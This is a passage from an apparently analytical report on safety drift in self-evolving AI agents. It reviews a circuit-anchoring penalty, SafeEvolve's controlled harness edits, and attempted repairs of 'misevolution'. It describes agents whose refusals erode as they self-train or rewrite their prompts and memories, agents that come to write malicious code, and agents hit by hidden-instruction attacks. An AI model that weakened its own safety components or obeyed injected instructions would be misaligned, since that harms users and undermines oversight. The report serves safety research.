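Capability drops by less than half a point, and the 5,000-step run is unusually long for this kind of study. However, the paper gives the penalty strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. The difference matters because, in the paper's test on one model, a strength of 0.5 gave a refusal rate of only about 90%. The paper also reports the same unprotected refusal rate, 69.85%, for two models, which may be a coincidence or an error.

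A strong penalty also made the model refuse more harmless requests, which the capability score doesn't show. Liu and colleagues say only that the rate of these refusals stayed below 18% at a strength of 0.8, which could still be far too high for a commercial assistant.

By a theorem in the paper, if the total penalty on the circuit is at most ε, the average refusal probability changes by at most C · √ε, so reducing ε to a quarter halves this limit. The theorem assumes that activations are bounded and that small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the features. It doesn't yield a minimum refusal rate, because it doesn't guarantee that training will keep ε small and Liu and colleagues give no value for C.

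The proof also treats the probability of refusal as depending only on the selected features. Liu and colleagues say their experiments verify this and the theorem does not assume it, but the proof needs it. Half of refusals survived when the circuit was switched off, which is a reason to doubt this. Later layers could also learn to respond differently to the same features, so refusals could decline while the circuit looked unchanged.

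A separate study suggests there may be no single circuit to protect. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for small groups of neurons that can produce refusals by themselves. Groups found independently in the same version of a model overlapped by only 26% on average. As safety training progressed over 20 versions, the overlap between the groups in successive versions fell from 98% to 78%. The study used ordinary safety training rather than self-evolution, and neurons rather than transcoder features. The result casts doubt on the assumption that a circuit found at the start will still serve the same function later, but it doesn't refute the anchoring method, since protecting one circuit might be enough to preserve refusals.

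The penalty and the transcoders are part of the training program, so a model that changes only its weights can't remove them. But the method needs gradients and a suitable transcoder for every layer. It also doesn't protect against drift when a loop rewrites the harness, because a new prompt or memory can change the activations without training.

### One component at a time

A simpler restriction for harnesses is to limit which parts the loop may change. SafeEvolve alternates between improving an agent's harness and training its model. Unlike most of the loops in this report, it is designed to make the agent safer as well as more useful, so its results don't show what happens when the score ignores safety.

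SafeEvolve can change only two components of the harness, a safety prompt and a collection of short written procedures called skills. The tools stay fixed. In each step, a stronger language model reads a summary of the agent's failures and proposes a change to one component. The agent then runs the same tasks with the old and new harnesses. SafeEvolve accepts the change if the average reward rises by a set margin with no serious loss in safety, usefulness or the validity of tool calls.

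SafeEvolve tests each edit with everything else unchanged, so any difference beyond noise must come from that edit. It stores every accepted edit as a new version, along with its parent, the evidence for it and a condition for undoing it. The language model that proposes edits is not allowed to change the tools, the tasks, the reward or the rule-based program that scores the results. This keeps the main safeguards outside the loop's reach, but the loop can still edit the safety prompt.

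In a ten-step run, SafeEvolve accepted five changes, and the number of skills grew from 26 to 47. The new skills raised Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate on AgentHarm from 29.0% to 77.0% without training the model. Training the model to use the skills raised the rate to 83.8%, but the agent's score on harmless AgentHarm tasks fell from 83.1 to 71.3. A second model improved on both measures.

These figures come from runs in which the harness stayed fixed while the model trained. Mao and colleagues also let the skills keep changing during training, with a new proposal due every ten steps, or about 20 in 200 steps.

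| Model | Refusal rate, skills fixed | Refusal rate, skills changing | Harm score, skills fixed | Harm score, skills changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8% | 63.0% | 12.3 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.9% | 6.3% | 15.5 | 41.0 |

The second model ended with a slightly lower refusal rate than it had before evolution (7.4%), even though the acceptance rule checked for increases in harm. One possible reason is bio-creep, since the rule compares each change only with its parent. Another is that the rule's own tasks missed a loss that AgentHarm detected. Mao and colleagues conclude that reliable gains need stronger checks on the system as a whole.

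Changing one component at a time also doesn't guarantee that good components work well together. When attackers hid instructions in its inputs, Qwen3-4B-Instruct completed 42.1% of tasks with the evolved prompt and 45.8% with the evolved skills, but only 38.8% with both.

Mao and colleagues do not report testing whether an edit can be undone. Restoring an old harness is easy, but a model that trained with a bad skill may keep the behaviour after the skill is removed. A full rollback would therefore also need to restore the weights and remove any training data that the faulty version produced. It still would not reverse actions the agent had already taken, such as sending an email.

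### Repairing lost safety

Shao and colleagues tried to repair several of the systems where they had found misevolution. They gave one of the models trained with Absolute Zero a further round of DPO on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe responses. They instructed the coding agent with accumulated strategies to treat memories as references and decide independently, and used a similar instruction in the 40 hand-written cases with misleading memories. In AFlow's evolved workflow, they added an instruction to avoid choosing unsafe answers in the final step.

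| System and measure | Before evolution | After evolution | After repair | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero 7B base, safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% | 72% |
| Coding agent with memory, refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Hand-written memory cases, unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| AFlow workflow, refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

No repair restored the original level. The first addressed a small loss, and its improvement of 13 more safe responses out of 400 could be due to chance, although it looks the most successful. The improvement in the coding agent's refusals is more convincing, but the agent still produced working malicious code for 13.1% of the requests, compared with 0.6% before it had any memory.

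The instructions had little downside. The coding agent solved 60% of 50 programming tasks both with and without the new instruction. Safety training requires extra computation, outside data and human supervision, which reduces the autonomy that self-training is meant to provide. The workflow repair also required people to first find the step causing the problem, and Shao and colleagues point out that nobody can easily predict which steps a future workflow will contain.

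A warning worked better against dangerous tools from outside. Qwen3-235B rejected 69.0% of projects with hidden malicious code when told to refuse unsafe ones, compared with 7.3% without the warning. The model had this weakness from the start, so the result offers little evidence about reversing drift. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues propose, but did not test, scanning each new tool for flaws and having a language model check it again whenever the agent reuses it in a new setting.

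All the tested repairs were applied once, to a system that had stopped evolving. If the loop continued, further self-training could weaken the added safety training just as it weakened the original. The instructions are even easier to lose, because they are in the prompts and workflows that such loops rewrite. A developer could keep them in a part of the harness that the loop can't edit, but new memories could still outweigh them.
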